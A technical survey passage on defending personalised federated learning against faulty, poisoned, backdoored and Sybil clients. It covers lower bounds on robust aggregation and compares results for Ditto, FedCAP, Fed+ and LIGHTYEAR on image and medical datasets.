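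Kundu and colleagues prove that training converges for convex and non-convex losses, even when some clients complete fewer steps than others. They do not bound an attacker's influence, and they tested outliers instead of attackers. They divided MNIST among 10 clients and inverted the brightness of all images at 10% of them, then did the same with 50 clients and 20%. In a harder version, each client also had noise in the images of two digits. All clients trained logistic regression, and the table gives average test accuracy in percent over five runs.

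| Method and penalty | 10 clients | 50 clients | 10 clients, noisy digits | 50 clients, noisy digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pFedMe, squared | 89.4 | 85.5 | 72.3 | 66.3 |
| FedAvg+, squared | 87.0 | 86.7 | 71.9 | 69.4 |
| FedGeoMed+, Huber on the whole difference | 91.5 | 91.4 | 78.3 | 76.2 |
| FedCoMed+, Huber on each parameter | 80.5 | 79.4 | 66.7 | 52.3 |

Capping the pull on the whole difference added 4.5 to 6.8 points over the squared version of the same method. Capping each parameter separately did worse than no cap, probably because the two versions used the same δ. A model with thousands of parameters can differ from the server's by much more than 0.1 in total length while each parameter differs by less than 0.1. The per-parameter cap then never takes effect, and the penalty acts as a squared one with α = 7.5. The corresponding value for FedAvg+ is about 0.68, so FedCoMed+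 probably coupled its clients about eleven times as strongly.

These results support using Huber penalties when some honest clients have unusual data. They do not cover clients that misreport their models, and the average includes the inverted clients. On four other datasets with very different clients, the robust rules for a single shared model performed worst, which is consistent with the median's failure in the Ditto tests.

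### FedCAP gives each client its own average

Later tests used stronger attacks. *FedCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps Ditto's penalty but replaces the single shared model with a different one for each client. When building client k's model, the server weights each client i in proportion to exp(s × cosine), where the cosine is that of the angle between the two clients' updates and s is a setting between 2 and 10. At s = 10, a client whose update has cosine 0.5 with client k's gets about 150 times the weight of one at cosine 0.

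The clients start each round from different models, so their raw updates are not comparable. Before comparing them, the server recomputes all the updates from a common reference model, a step called calibration. Calibration also changes the direction of an exaggerated update, which the cosine can detect. Finally, the server permanently removes any client whose calibrated update is longer than 10. This limit matters in theory because the exponential weights are never zero and a squared penalty has no cap.

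The tests had 20 clients with two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs each, 100 clients with handwritten characters, and 36 phone users whose devices recorded six activities. In most tests, 30% of clients were hostile. The attacks included wrong labels, reversed signs, scaled updates, "A little is enough", inner product manipulation, and Min-Max and Min-Sum, which shift updates as far as possible while keeping them within the spread of honest ones. On CIFAR-10, honest clients' accuracy stayed between 84.0% and 85.0% under six of these attacks, against 85.6% without attackers. On handwriting under "A little is enough", FedCAP reached 85.2%, while plain averaging and six robust rules for a shared model all ended at 2.9%.

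The most useful result comes from removing parts of the method, here on CIFAR-10.

| Parts in use | No attack | A little is enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Inner product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty only | 82.7 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 11.0 |
| Similarity weights only | 83.5 | 78.7 | 48.8 | 56.3 | 83.1 |
| Weights and penalty | 83.6 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 83.1 |
| Weights and calibration | 85.1 | 84.3 | 83.5 | 83.8 | 83.7 |
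| All three | 85.6 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 84.3 |

The first row is essentially Ditto. It withstands the three attacks whose updates resemble honest ones but fails against inner product manipulation, which used much larger updates in these tests. Its accuracy under that attack is 11%, far below the 50% a client could get by guessing between its two classes. Such a result is possible because the penalty has a breakdown point of zero. Any client that had kept a separately trained model as an alternative would have avoided it.

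The last two rows differ by less than one point in every column, so the penalty added little once each client had a good set of weights. It recovered 21 points when attackers could manipulate the weights, as under Min-Max without calibration. Deleting attackers by the length of their updates mattered less than one might expect. On CIFAR-10 and the phone data, the server missed every client that used "A little is enough", yet the average loss of accuracy was below one point.

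FedCAP's tests also contradict part of the earlier advice on Ditto. Combining Ditto with the median or the trimmed mean lowered its accuracy in most cases, whereas clipping and Krum had improved it in 2020. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to these rules failing to identify hostile clients when the honest clients differ from one another. A robust rule therefore probably helps Ditto only if it also works on the honest clients' data when there is no attack.

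Some caution is needed about FedCAP itself. Its settings came from a grid search, and its score for each client is usually the better of two models' scores. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker who knew FedCAP's rules would find them hard to evade, but they leave such attacks to future work.

### Poison that arrives through related tasks

In the tests so far, a server mixes all clients' updates, whereas in federated multi-task learning, estimated relations between tasks determine which clients influence which others. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning* (2020) defines three attacks for this setting. A direct attack poisons the data of the clients it aims to harm. An indirect attack poisons only other clients' data and harms its targets through the joint training. A hybrid attack does both.

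The paper treats the choice of poison as a two-level optimisation problem. The attacker varies the injected data, and for each choice the devices train jointly on the clean and poisoned records. The problem therefore concerns the models after this training, which the influence matrix also measures.

For a squared penalty with fixed edges, we can use that matrix to compare the three attacks. In the earlier chain of three devices with α = 0.5, an error in the last device's own data moves that device's model five times as far as the same error in the first device's data, and a hybrid attack adds the two shifts. The indirect attack is weaker, but the target cannot find it by inspecting its own records. If training also estimates the edges from the data, poisoned data can change them too, and the effects no longer simply add.

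The Ditto tests include one method of this type, MOCHA, a multi-task method by Smith and colleagues that learns a matrix of relations between devices along with their models. When 80% of the 23 vehicles had wrong labels, MOCHA reached 82.9% accuracy, while the shared model fell to 26.0% and vehicles that trained alone reached 85.7%. The learned relations therefore prevented most of the damage, but at that level of poisoning they gave no benefit over training alone.

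### Backdoors in personal models

None of the accuracies above would reveal a backdoor, and Li and colleagues leave backdoor attacks to future work. Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) evaluated personalised methods against these attacks in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*. Judging by their titles, two later papers, *You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) and *Lurking in the shadows* (2024), argue that personalised methods can be backdoored, and the second covers stealthy attacks.

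Theory suggests that the form of personalisation makes a large difference. Under Ditto, a linear model with any α above zero eventually copies the shared model's coefficient for a trigger absent from the client's data, as in the earlier example of a feature that never varies in honest data. Lowering α only slows the copying. With α = 0.05 and a step size of 0.1, each step closes 1% of the gap, so the client has copied about 63% of the backdoor after 100 steps and more than 99% after 500.

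Keeping the final layer private, as in the method of Toso and colleagues, removes one route for a backdoor, whereas a penalty on the distance between whole models removes none. If each client trains that layer from scratch on its own data, an attacker cannot control how the client turns features into predictions, so a backdoor that depends on the attacker's final layer fails. A backdoor can still work if it makes triggered inputs produce the same features as genuine examples of the target class, because the client's own final layer will classify those features as that class.

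### Faulty clients in hospitals and handwriting

In the newest study, *Beyond Parameter Space* (August 2026), Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay trained networks of five to eight clients in which every client sent its model to every other. The data were handwriting, tissue slides from five hospitals, skin images from six medical centres, ultrasound scans and chest X-rays. The number of malfunctioning clients ranged from one to all but one. These clients added noise to their models, reversed the signs, or sent random weights.

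In the proposed method, LIGHTYEAR, each client tests the models it receives on its own validation data. It compares how the predictions of its own model and the received model would respond to small changes in their last layers, and accepts the received model if the responses are similar enough. The client then moves its model towards the accepted models by a fraction that shrinks with every round. The table gives accuracy in percent on handwriting with eight clients, some of which send models with reversed signs.

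| Method | 1 faulty | 3 faulty | 4 faulty | 5 faulty | 7 faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 83.6 | 21.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Ditto | 84.3 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Clipped differences | 83.8 | 67.6 | 42.1 | 16.7 | 2.4 |
| Distance threshold | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 81.2 |
| LIGHTYEAR | 90.6 | 90.2 | 90.1 | 88.7 | 86.9 |

Ditto does much worse here than in its original tests, where it still reached 67.5% on FEMNIST with 80% of clients sending random parameters. The attack and the size of the federation differ, but a coupling too strong for the attack could also cause such a collapse, as α = 0.5 did in the earlier table. The clipping method, which takes steps on a Huber penalty, declines more slowly than plain averaging. The theory of clipping assumes that only a small share of clients is hostile, so the method's failure when four or more of the eight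 are faulty is expected. The accuracy of the distance threshold, the filter of Fang and colleagues, hardly changes with the number of faulty clients, which suggests that its users accept few models from any client, faulty or not.

On tissue slides, one faulty client out of five was enough to hurt the accuracy of nearly every method. The task has two classes, so guessing gives about 50%. With noise added at one client, plain averaging reached 58.8%, Ditto 64.1%, clipping 58.8% and the distance threshold 50.2%. Krum reached 80.2% and LIGHTYEAR 89.5%.

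The noise on the tissue task had a standard deviation of only 1.5% of each parameter's value. On handwriting it was about 120%, yet plain averaging with one faulty client still reached 86.0%. The tissue network was far larger, and Konstantin and colleagues also found its training less stable because the hospitals differ so much. All the bounds on influence in this field limit how far a model moves, but in a deep network that distance may be a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost. A message only 1.5% away from a sound model will also pass any distance test loose enough to admit honest neighbours.

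The study averages accuracy over all clients and does not compare LIGHTYEAR with clients training separately. When seven of the eight clients are faulty, the honest one has nobody to learn from, so LIGHTYEAR's accuracy in that case, 80% to 87% depending on the kind of fault, is a rough substitute for the missing baseline. By that estimate, collaboration appears to add 4 to 10 percentage points when one client is faulty. The faults were also independent of the defence, and no client tried to imitate the responses that LIGHTYEAR looks for.

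### Mostly stars

Four of these studies report the accuracy of personalised training with corrupted or outlying clients. The Ditto and Fed+ studies used a star graph, with a server at the centre. FedCAP also has a server, although its similarity weights amount to a graph that changes every round. The 2026 study used a complete graph, and its clients average models instead of being penalised for differences between them. MOCHA's result on the vehicle data is the only accuracy given above for learned relations between devices. None of the four studies tested personal models trained with a penalty on the edges of a sparse, fixed graph that included an attacker. The experiments with total variation penalties used a sparser random graph, but their goal was the same model on every device.

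On a star or a complete graph, all honest clients are equally far from the attacker. The tests can therefore show how coupling strength and the shape of the penalty affect accuracy, but not whether distance, light boundary edges or the attacker's position limit the damage. The only evidence on those questions comes from derivations for simple losses. A designer would need to simulate the intended graph with the attacker at several positions, including the best-connected one, and compare the results with separate training.

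## When does the protection fail at any coupling strength?

The coupling strength sets how much a device relies on its neighbours' reports, whether true or false. A penalty or an aggregation rule can separate true reports from false ones only if they look different. If they don't, any value of α or λ leaves the device either giving up useful information from honest neighbours or accepting some false reports.

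### Two worlds with the same reports

Suppose ten devices have unlimited data, so honest ones report their exact means. Nine report 0 and one reports 10. If all ten are honest and the tenth has unusual data, the best shared model is the overall average, 1. If the tenth report is false, the best shared model for the nine honest devices is 0. A rule that uses only the reports has to give the same answer in both cases. An answer of 0.5 is off by 0.5 in each case, and any other answer is off by more in one of them.

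If f of n devices report a value shifted by D, the unavoidable error is fD/(2n). Longer training doesn't reduce this error, because it doesn't come from noise. The error has no upper limit unless D has one, so a guarantee of closeness to the best shared model has to assume a limit on how much honest devices differ.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a theorem. Let δ be the hostile fraction, μ the strong convexity of the losses, and ζ² a bound on the average squared difference between an honest device's gradient and the honest average. For any training algorithm, there are losses for which the shared model's excess loss is at least of order

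δζ²/μ.

The number of training rounds does not appear in the bound.

A fixed ζ suits the mean example, where all losses have the same curvature, but it fails for ordinary least squares. If a feature equals 1 in one device's only record and 0 in another's, the first device's gradient grows with that feature's coefficient while the second's stays at zero. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the average squared difference be as large as G² + B²‖∇L_H‖², where L_H is the honest devices' average loss. They prove that a guarantee is possible only if f/n is below 1/(2 + B²), and that the excess loss can then still be as large as

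(1/8μ) · f G² / (n − (2 + B²) f).

For one attacker among ten devices, this is G²/(64μ) when B = 0 and G²/(40μ) when B² = 3. When B² = 8, the one attacker can make the error arbitrarily large.

In the proof, so few attackers can succeed because most devices are honest but have nearly flat losses, so their data barely constrain the model. One group of f devices pulls the model towards 0, and another group of f pulls it towards a distant point z. One of these two groups is hostile, but the reports don't reveal which, and the remaining devices' data can't settle it.

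One way around these bounds is to use a model large enough to fit every honest device's data perfectly. All honest gradients are then zero at the same point, so disagreement late in training exposes the attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the exact optimum if the fraction of hostile devices is small enough, and argue that large neural networks usually fit the data this well. However, the theorem concerns the training loss. If devices need different predictions for the same input, a shared model can't provide them, even if it fits all the training records.

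### What a device can check against its own data

Part of the two-world argument does not apply to personal models. *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) describes two users who hold the same kind of example but label it differently, while all other users hold only examples of another kind. One of the two is lying, and either could be the liar. No single classifier can serve the truthful user in both cases, even with unlimited data. With personal classifiers, each user can get a classifier that fits the labels it reported, so the lie harms no honest user.

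This works because each user has enough data of its own. A short derivation shows what happens in the mean example when it doesn't. Six devices report a mean of 0 and three report Δ, all without sampling error. The tenth device has an average y with sampling variance v = 1 and wants to know its own true mean. Again there are two worlds:

- Its true mean is 0, and the three devices that report Δ are attackers.
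- Its true mean is Δ, and the other three are honest devices like itself. The six are honest too, but have different data.

The nine reports are the same in both worlds, so the device can use only y to tell them apart. The best test picks whichever of 0 and Δ is closer to y, and it is wrong with probability Φ(−Δ/(2√v)). This is 31% if Δ is one standard error, 16% if it is two and 0.6% if it is five. Counting neighbours doesn't help, because the device doesn't know whether it belongs to the majority.

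The device could choose an estimate between 0 and Δ. Even the best such estimate has an expected squared error of at least 0.20 in one of the worlds when Δ = 1, and at least 0.45 when Δ = 2. Training alone gives an error of 1, and a device told which clients to trust would have an error of 0. A lie of two standard errors can therefore remove nearly half of the possible gain from collaboration, whatever the rule or coupling strength.

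Checking each neighbour directly is no better. Suppose the device rejects any neighbour whose report is too far from y, with the threshold set so that an honest neighbour with the same true mean and equally noisy data fails 5% of the time. That threshold is 2.77 standard errors. An attacker who knows the true mean and reports a value one standard error above it fails less than 4% of the time. This is less often than an honest neighbour fails, because the attacker's report has no noise of its own.

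The closest published result concerns a shared target. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, consider many sources that each supply k samples, such as phone users whose typing reveals which words follow a given phrase. A fraction ε of the sources is hostile, and each honest source's distribution is within a distance η of the target. (The distance adds up the absolute differences between probabilities.) Even with infinitely many sources, no algorithm can get closer to the target than

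2η + ε/√(2k)

more than half the time. With ε = 0.1, k = 100 and identical honest sources, the limit is 0.007. Further sources don't lower it, because the attackers' share stays the same and their lies are hidden by the random variation between honest batches.

In that formula, the hostile fraction multiplies the sampling error, because all honest sources have nearly the same target and can outvote the attackers. This factor is lost for the device in the two-world example, because the device could belong to an honest minority, and even a large majority of neighbours can't determine what its model should be.

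Yu and Fang (2026) reported a related limit for poisoned data in *Near Optimal Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attack*. They measure how much an attack raises a shared model's error above that of the best possible model. With n samples per worker and identically distributed honest data, no defence can guarantee keeping this increase below order 1/√n. If the honest data differ, the limit has an additional term of order 1/√γ, where γ describes how closely the honest datasets are related.

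Their defence reaches this limit, apart from logarithmic factors, as the number of workers grows without bound. It trains a second model to make the differences between the workers' datasets as visible as possible, and reduces the weight of workers far from the majority. In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, it gave higher accuracy and fewer successful attacks than Krum and the geometric median, under both label flipping and backdoors. The method assumes that workers with poisoned data still follow the algorithm, but a Byzantine worker could falsify the outputs the server uses to judge it. The near-optimality result also concerns one shared model, so it doesn't extend to an honest device with unusual data.

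A device can always fall back on training alone, but it then needs more data. Qiao shows that separate training for n users takes about n times as many samples in total as training for one. If the users share one correct labelling and their number is not large compared with the complexity of the classifiers, his method reduces this factor to order ηn + ln n, where η is now the hostile fraction. With 100 users, ten of them hostile, the factor is about 15 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

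No method can avoid the part of the sample requirement that grows with ηn. In Qiao's proof, only one honest user has informative data, and each attacker imitates that user with a different set of labels. Since the learner can't tell the honest user from the attackers, it has to collect enough samples from each of them. Qiao's method also searches through groups of users, which takes exponential time. He conjectures that no efficient algorithm can still save a substantial number of samples once the number of attackers grows with the size of the network.

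### Those who most need help can check it least

The devices that gain most from their neighbours have the fewest records for checking them. The table shows this for a large, complete network in which individual records have a standard deviation of 5 and the true means vary between devices with variance 0.25. The last column gives the smallest misstatement by a neighbour that the device would detect 80% of the time, using a test that wrongly flags an exact and truthful report 5% of the time.

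| Records per device | Error alone | Error with best honest coupling | Smallest lie caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6.25 | 0.24 | 7.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.4 |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.0096 | 0.28 |

With four records, a device could remove 96% of its error by trusting honest neighbours, but it would often miss a neighbour that is wrong by 5. With 2,500 records, it can detect neighbours that are wrong by much less, but it has almost nothing to gain from trusting the honest ones. The last column is also optimistic because the test ignores real differences between honest devices. Allowing for them would require a higher threshold.

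Attackers reduce the gain from collaboration even when all honest devices have the same true mean. In their work on fine-tuning personalisation, Allouah and colleagues cite a lower bound for full collaboration in this case. With f attackers among n devices, the squared error can't fall below order (f + 1)/n times that of a device alone. For ten devices, one attacker raises this factor from 0.1 to 0.2, ignoring constants. Weaker coupling can't improve on this bound, because it lets more of the device's own noise into its estimate.

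Trusted reference data can make up for a device's lack of records. The device needs about 196 records to catch a lie of 1 as reliably as in the table, and some of these could be trusted reference records. The trusted records have to come from the device's own distribution, or the check will penalise honest neighbours who resemble the device and favour those who resemble the reference data. Chen and colleagues (2025), who studied how to guess the number of attackers, point out that good reference data held by a server may be so similar to the clients' data that they raise privacy concerns. Someone also has to collect the reference data and protect them from the attacker.

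### One attacker with many names

In a Sybil attack, one attacker registers many false clients. This defeats any rule that counts identities once the attacker controls more of them than the rule tolerates.

Tests by Chen and colleagues show how abruptly such a rule fails. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, four of which sent random noise. With moderately uneven class mixtures across clients, a trimmed mean reached 74.2% accuracy when set for four attackers, but only 24.0% when set for three. An attacker who knows the setting therefore needs only one more identity than the defender expected.

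Limiting each neighbour's weight doesn't solve this. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025), the server learns the clients' weights along with the shared model. No client's weight may exceed a cap, and only a fixed number of clients may have any weight. The method did better than existing defences in the paper's tests, which included one with 200 clients, 80 of them malicious. With those numbers, if the server excluded 80 honest clients and weighted the other 120 equally, each would have a weight of 1/120, but the attackers would together hold two thirds of the total.

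The server looks for clients whose gradients agree with one another and whose reported losses are low, and colluders can fake both. Setting the cap for equal weights requires knowing the number of attackers. The method also needs two rounds of communication per training step, though Parsa and colleagues report that faster convergence offsets much of the extra communication.

Capping the combined weight of all unverified neighbours works better. Under a squared penalty, let A be the total weight of one device's edges to attackers who all send the same value. In the mean example, the bound derived earlier for a single attacker then limits the device's movement to 2αA/(1 + 2αA) of their lie. With α = 1 and 100 false identities on edges of weight 1, this is 99.5%. If all unverified neighbours share a total weight of 0.1, it is 17%, however many names the attacker uses. But honest newcomers also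 share that weight, so they contribute little until someone verifies them.

Verification may require certificates, approved hardware or legal identities, which can exclude devices whose owners want to remain anonymous. It also establishes only who is sending a message, so a verified hospital with a broken scanner or a stolen password still passes the check.

A distance penalty on a star graph is an exception, because it limits how far each client can move no matter how many false identities the server admits. This limit holds unless the client's loss has a bounded gradient that the penalty's pull can exceed. On a general graph, each additional edge can add another pull of λ.

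### Small lies told together

Attackers can shift the average without reporting extreme values. Suppose 16 honest devices have models with a standard deviation of 1 around their average, and four attackers all report a value 1 above it. On average, two or three honest devices will report even higher values, so a rule that trims the four highest reports will usually remove those honest reports first. Without trimming, the attackers move the overall average by 0.2. The honest average has a sampling error of 0.25, so nobody can reliably detect the shift in a single round.

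Over many rounds, the shift becomes easier to distinguish from the noise but also does more damage. If the messages are gradients with fresh noise in every round, the attackers' contributions add up to 20 after 100 rounds, while the honest workers' errors partly cancel and add up to only about 2.5. Karimireddy and colleagues describe such attacks as the strongest known against workers with identical data. They counter them with momentum, where each worker sends a running average of its gradients. Averaging over about ten rounds removes most of the noise that hides the shift.

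Momentum doesn't remove real differences between devices, because they persist from round to round. In tests with 25 workers, five of them hostile, Karimireddy and colleagues found that small coordinated deviations did much more harm when the workers' data differed, and that momentum alone was not enough. Adding bucketing, which averages the workers' messages in small random groups before applying a robust rule, helped against almost every attack.

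With a squared penalty and a strongly convex loss, the earlier bound implies that a fixed false message shifts a device's model by less than the message's own error, even after many rounds. This agrees with the FedCAP tests, where the server failed to detect many attackers of this kind but accuracy fell only slightly. The guarantee is weaker against attackers who adjust their messages to stay just ahead of a device's model, as imitators on learned graphs can.

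Backdoors remain a problem even for devices with plenty of data. If a trigger never occurs in a device's records, the device's sampling error for the trigger's coefficient is infinite, so it has no basis for rejecting any value a neighbour reports. The model's overall error may not reveal such an attack, so Yu and Fang measure the attacker's possible gain separately.

If devices learned only what their own records could confirm, a hospital that has never seen a rare disease couldn't learn to recognise it from a hospital that has. A true report about the disease has the same form as a backdoor, because both specify how to respond to an input that the first hospital has never seen. Trusted examples of the disease would show which one it had received, but only for the triggers that someone thought to include. If the hospital trains without the others, it avoids the backdoor but can't recognise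 the disease.

### What a defence costs when nobody attacks

A rule that tolerates attackers must sometimes ignore honest devices. The earlier bound of Chen and colleagues applies to a rule that withstands f̂ attackers when the actual number f is no larger. Relative to the variance of the honest reports, the rule's worst-case squared error is at least f̂/(n − f − f̂). This formula follows from the two-world argument. Suppose f̂ devices report −1 and all others report 0. The devices that report −1 might all be attackers, in which case the honest ones agree perfectly and the rule has to return exactly 0. But they might also be honest, with the f attackers among the devices that report 0. The reports are the same, so the rule still returns 0, but the honest average is −p, where p = f̂/(n − f). The squared error is p² and the variance of the honest reports is p(1 − p), so their ratio is p/(1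 − p), which equals f̂/(n − f − f̂).

With 16 clients, no attackers and a rule that withstands seven, the bound is 7/9, or 0.78. The table shows how accuracy changed in the CIFAR-10 tests, which had no attackers, as the trimmed mean was set to tolerate more of them. Accuracies are in percent, for three degrees of unevenness in the clients' class mixtures.

| Attackers allowed for | Bound | Very uneven | Moderately uneven | Nearly even |
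| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 65.6 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 53.0 | 77.1 | 79.6 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 48.5 | 76.8 | 77.9 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 43.4 | 75.0 | 77.9 |

Allowing for seven attackers loses just over two points when the clients are nearly alike and 22 when they are very different. The bound is a multiple of the variance between honest clients, so the networks where personal models are most useful also lose the most from this kind of protection.

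A client with a personal model can recover part of the loss by relying less on the aggregate. In the mean example with 16 clients, v = 1 and τ² = 0.25, Allouah and colleagues' formula gives a collaboration level of 0.79 with no robust rule and no attackers. With a rule that tolerates seven attackers and has the smallest possible error, the level falls to 0.44, even if all the clients are honest. The precaution therefore removes much of the benefit of collaborating.

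Some rules don't need an estimate of the number of attackers, but they can still reduce accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest workers that held different data, with classes of very unequal size. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, the geometric median 82.6% and the median of each coordinate 80.4%. The models trained with the medians had mostly learned the two or three largest classes. Clipping each message around a central estimate also reached 98.8%, but the clipping radius has to suit how much honest workers differ.

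Bucketing in pairs raised the geometric median to 97.3% and the coordinate median to 95.6% in the same test. But one hostile message contaminates its whole bucket, so bucketing can increase the share of inputs that attackers corrupt. Five attackers among 25 workers send 20% of the messages but can contaminate five of the 13 buckets, or 38%.
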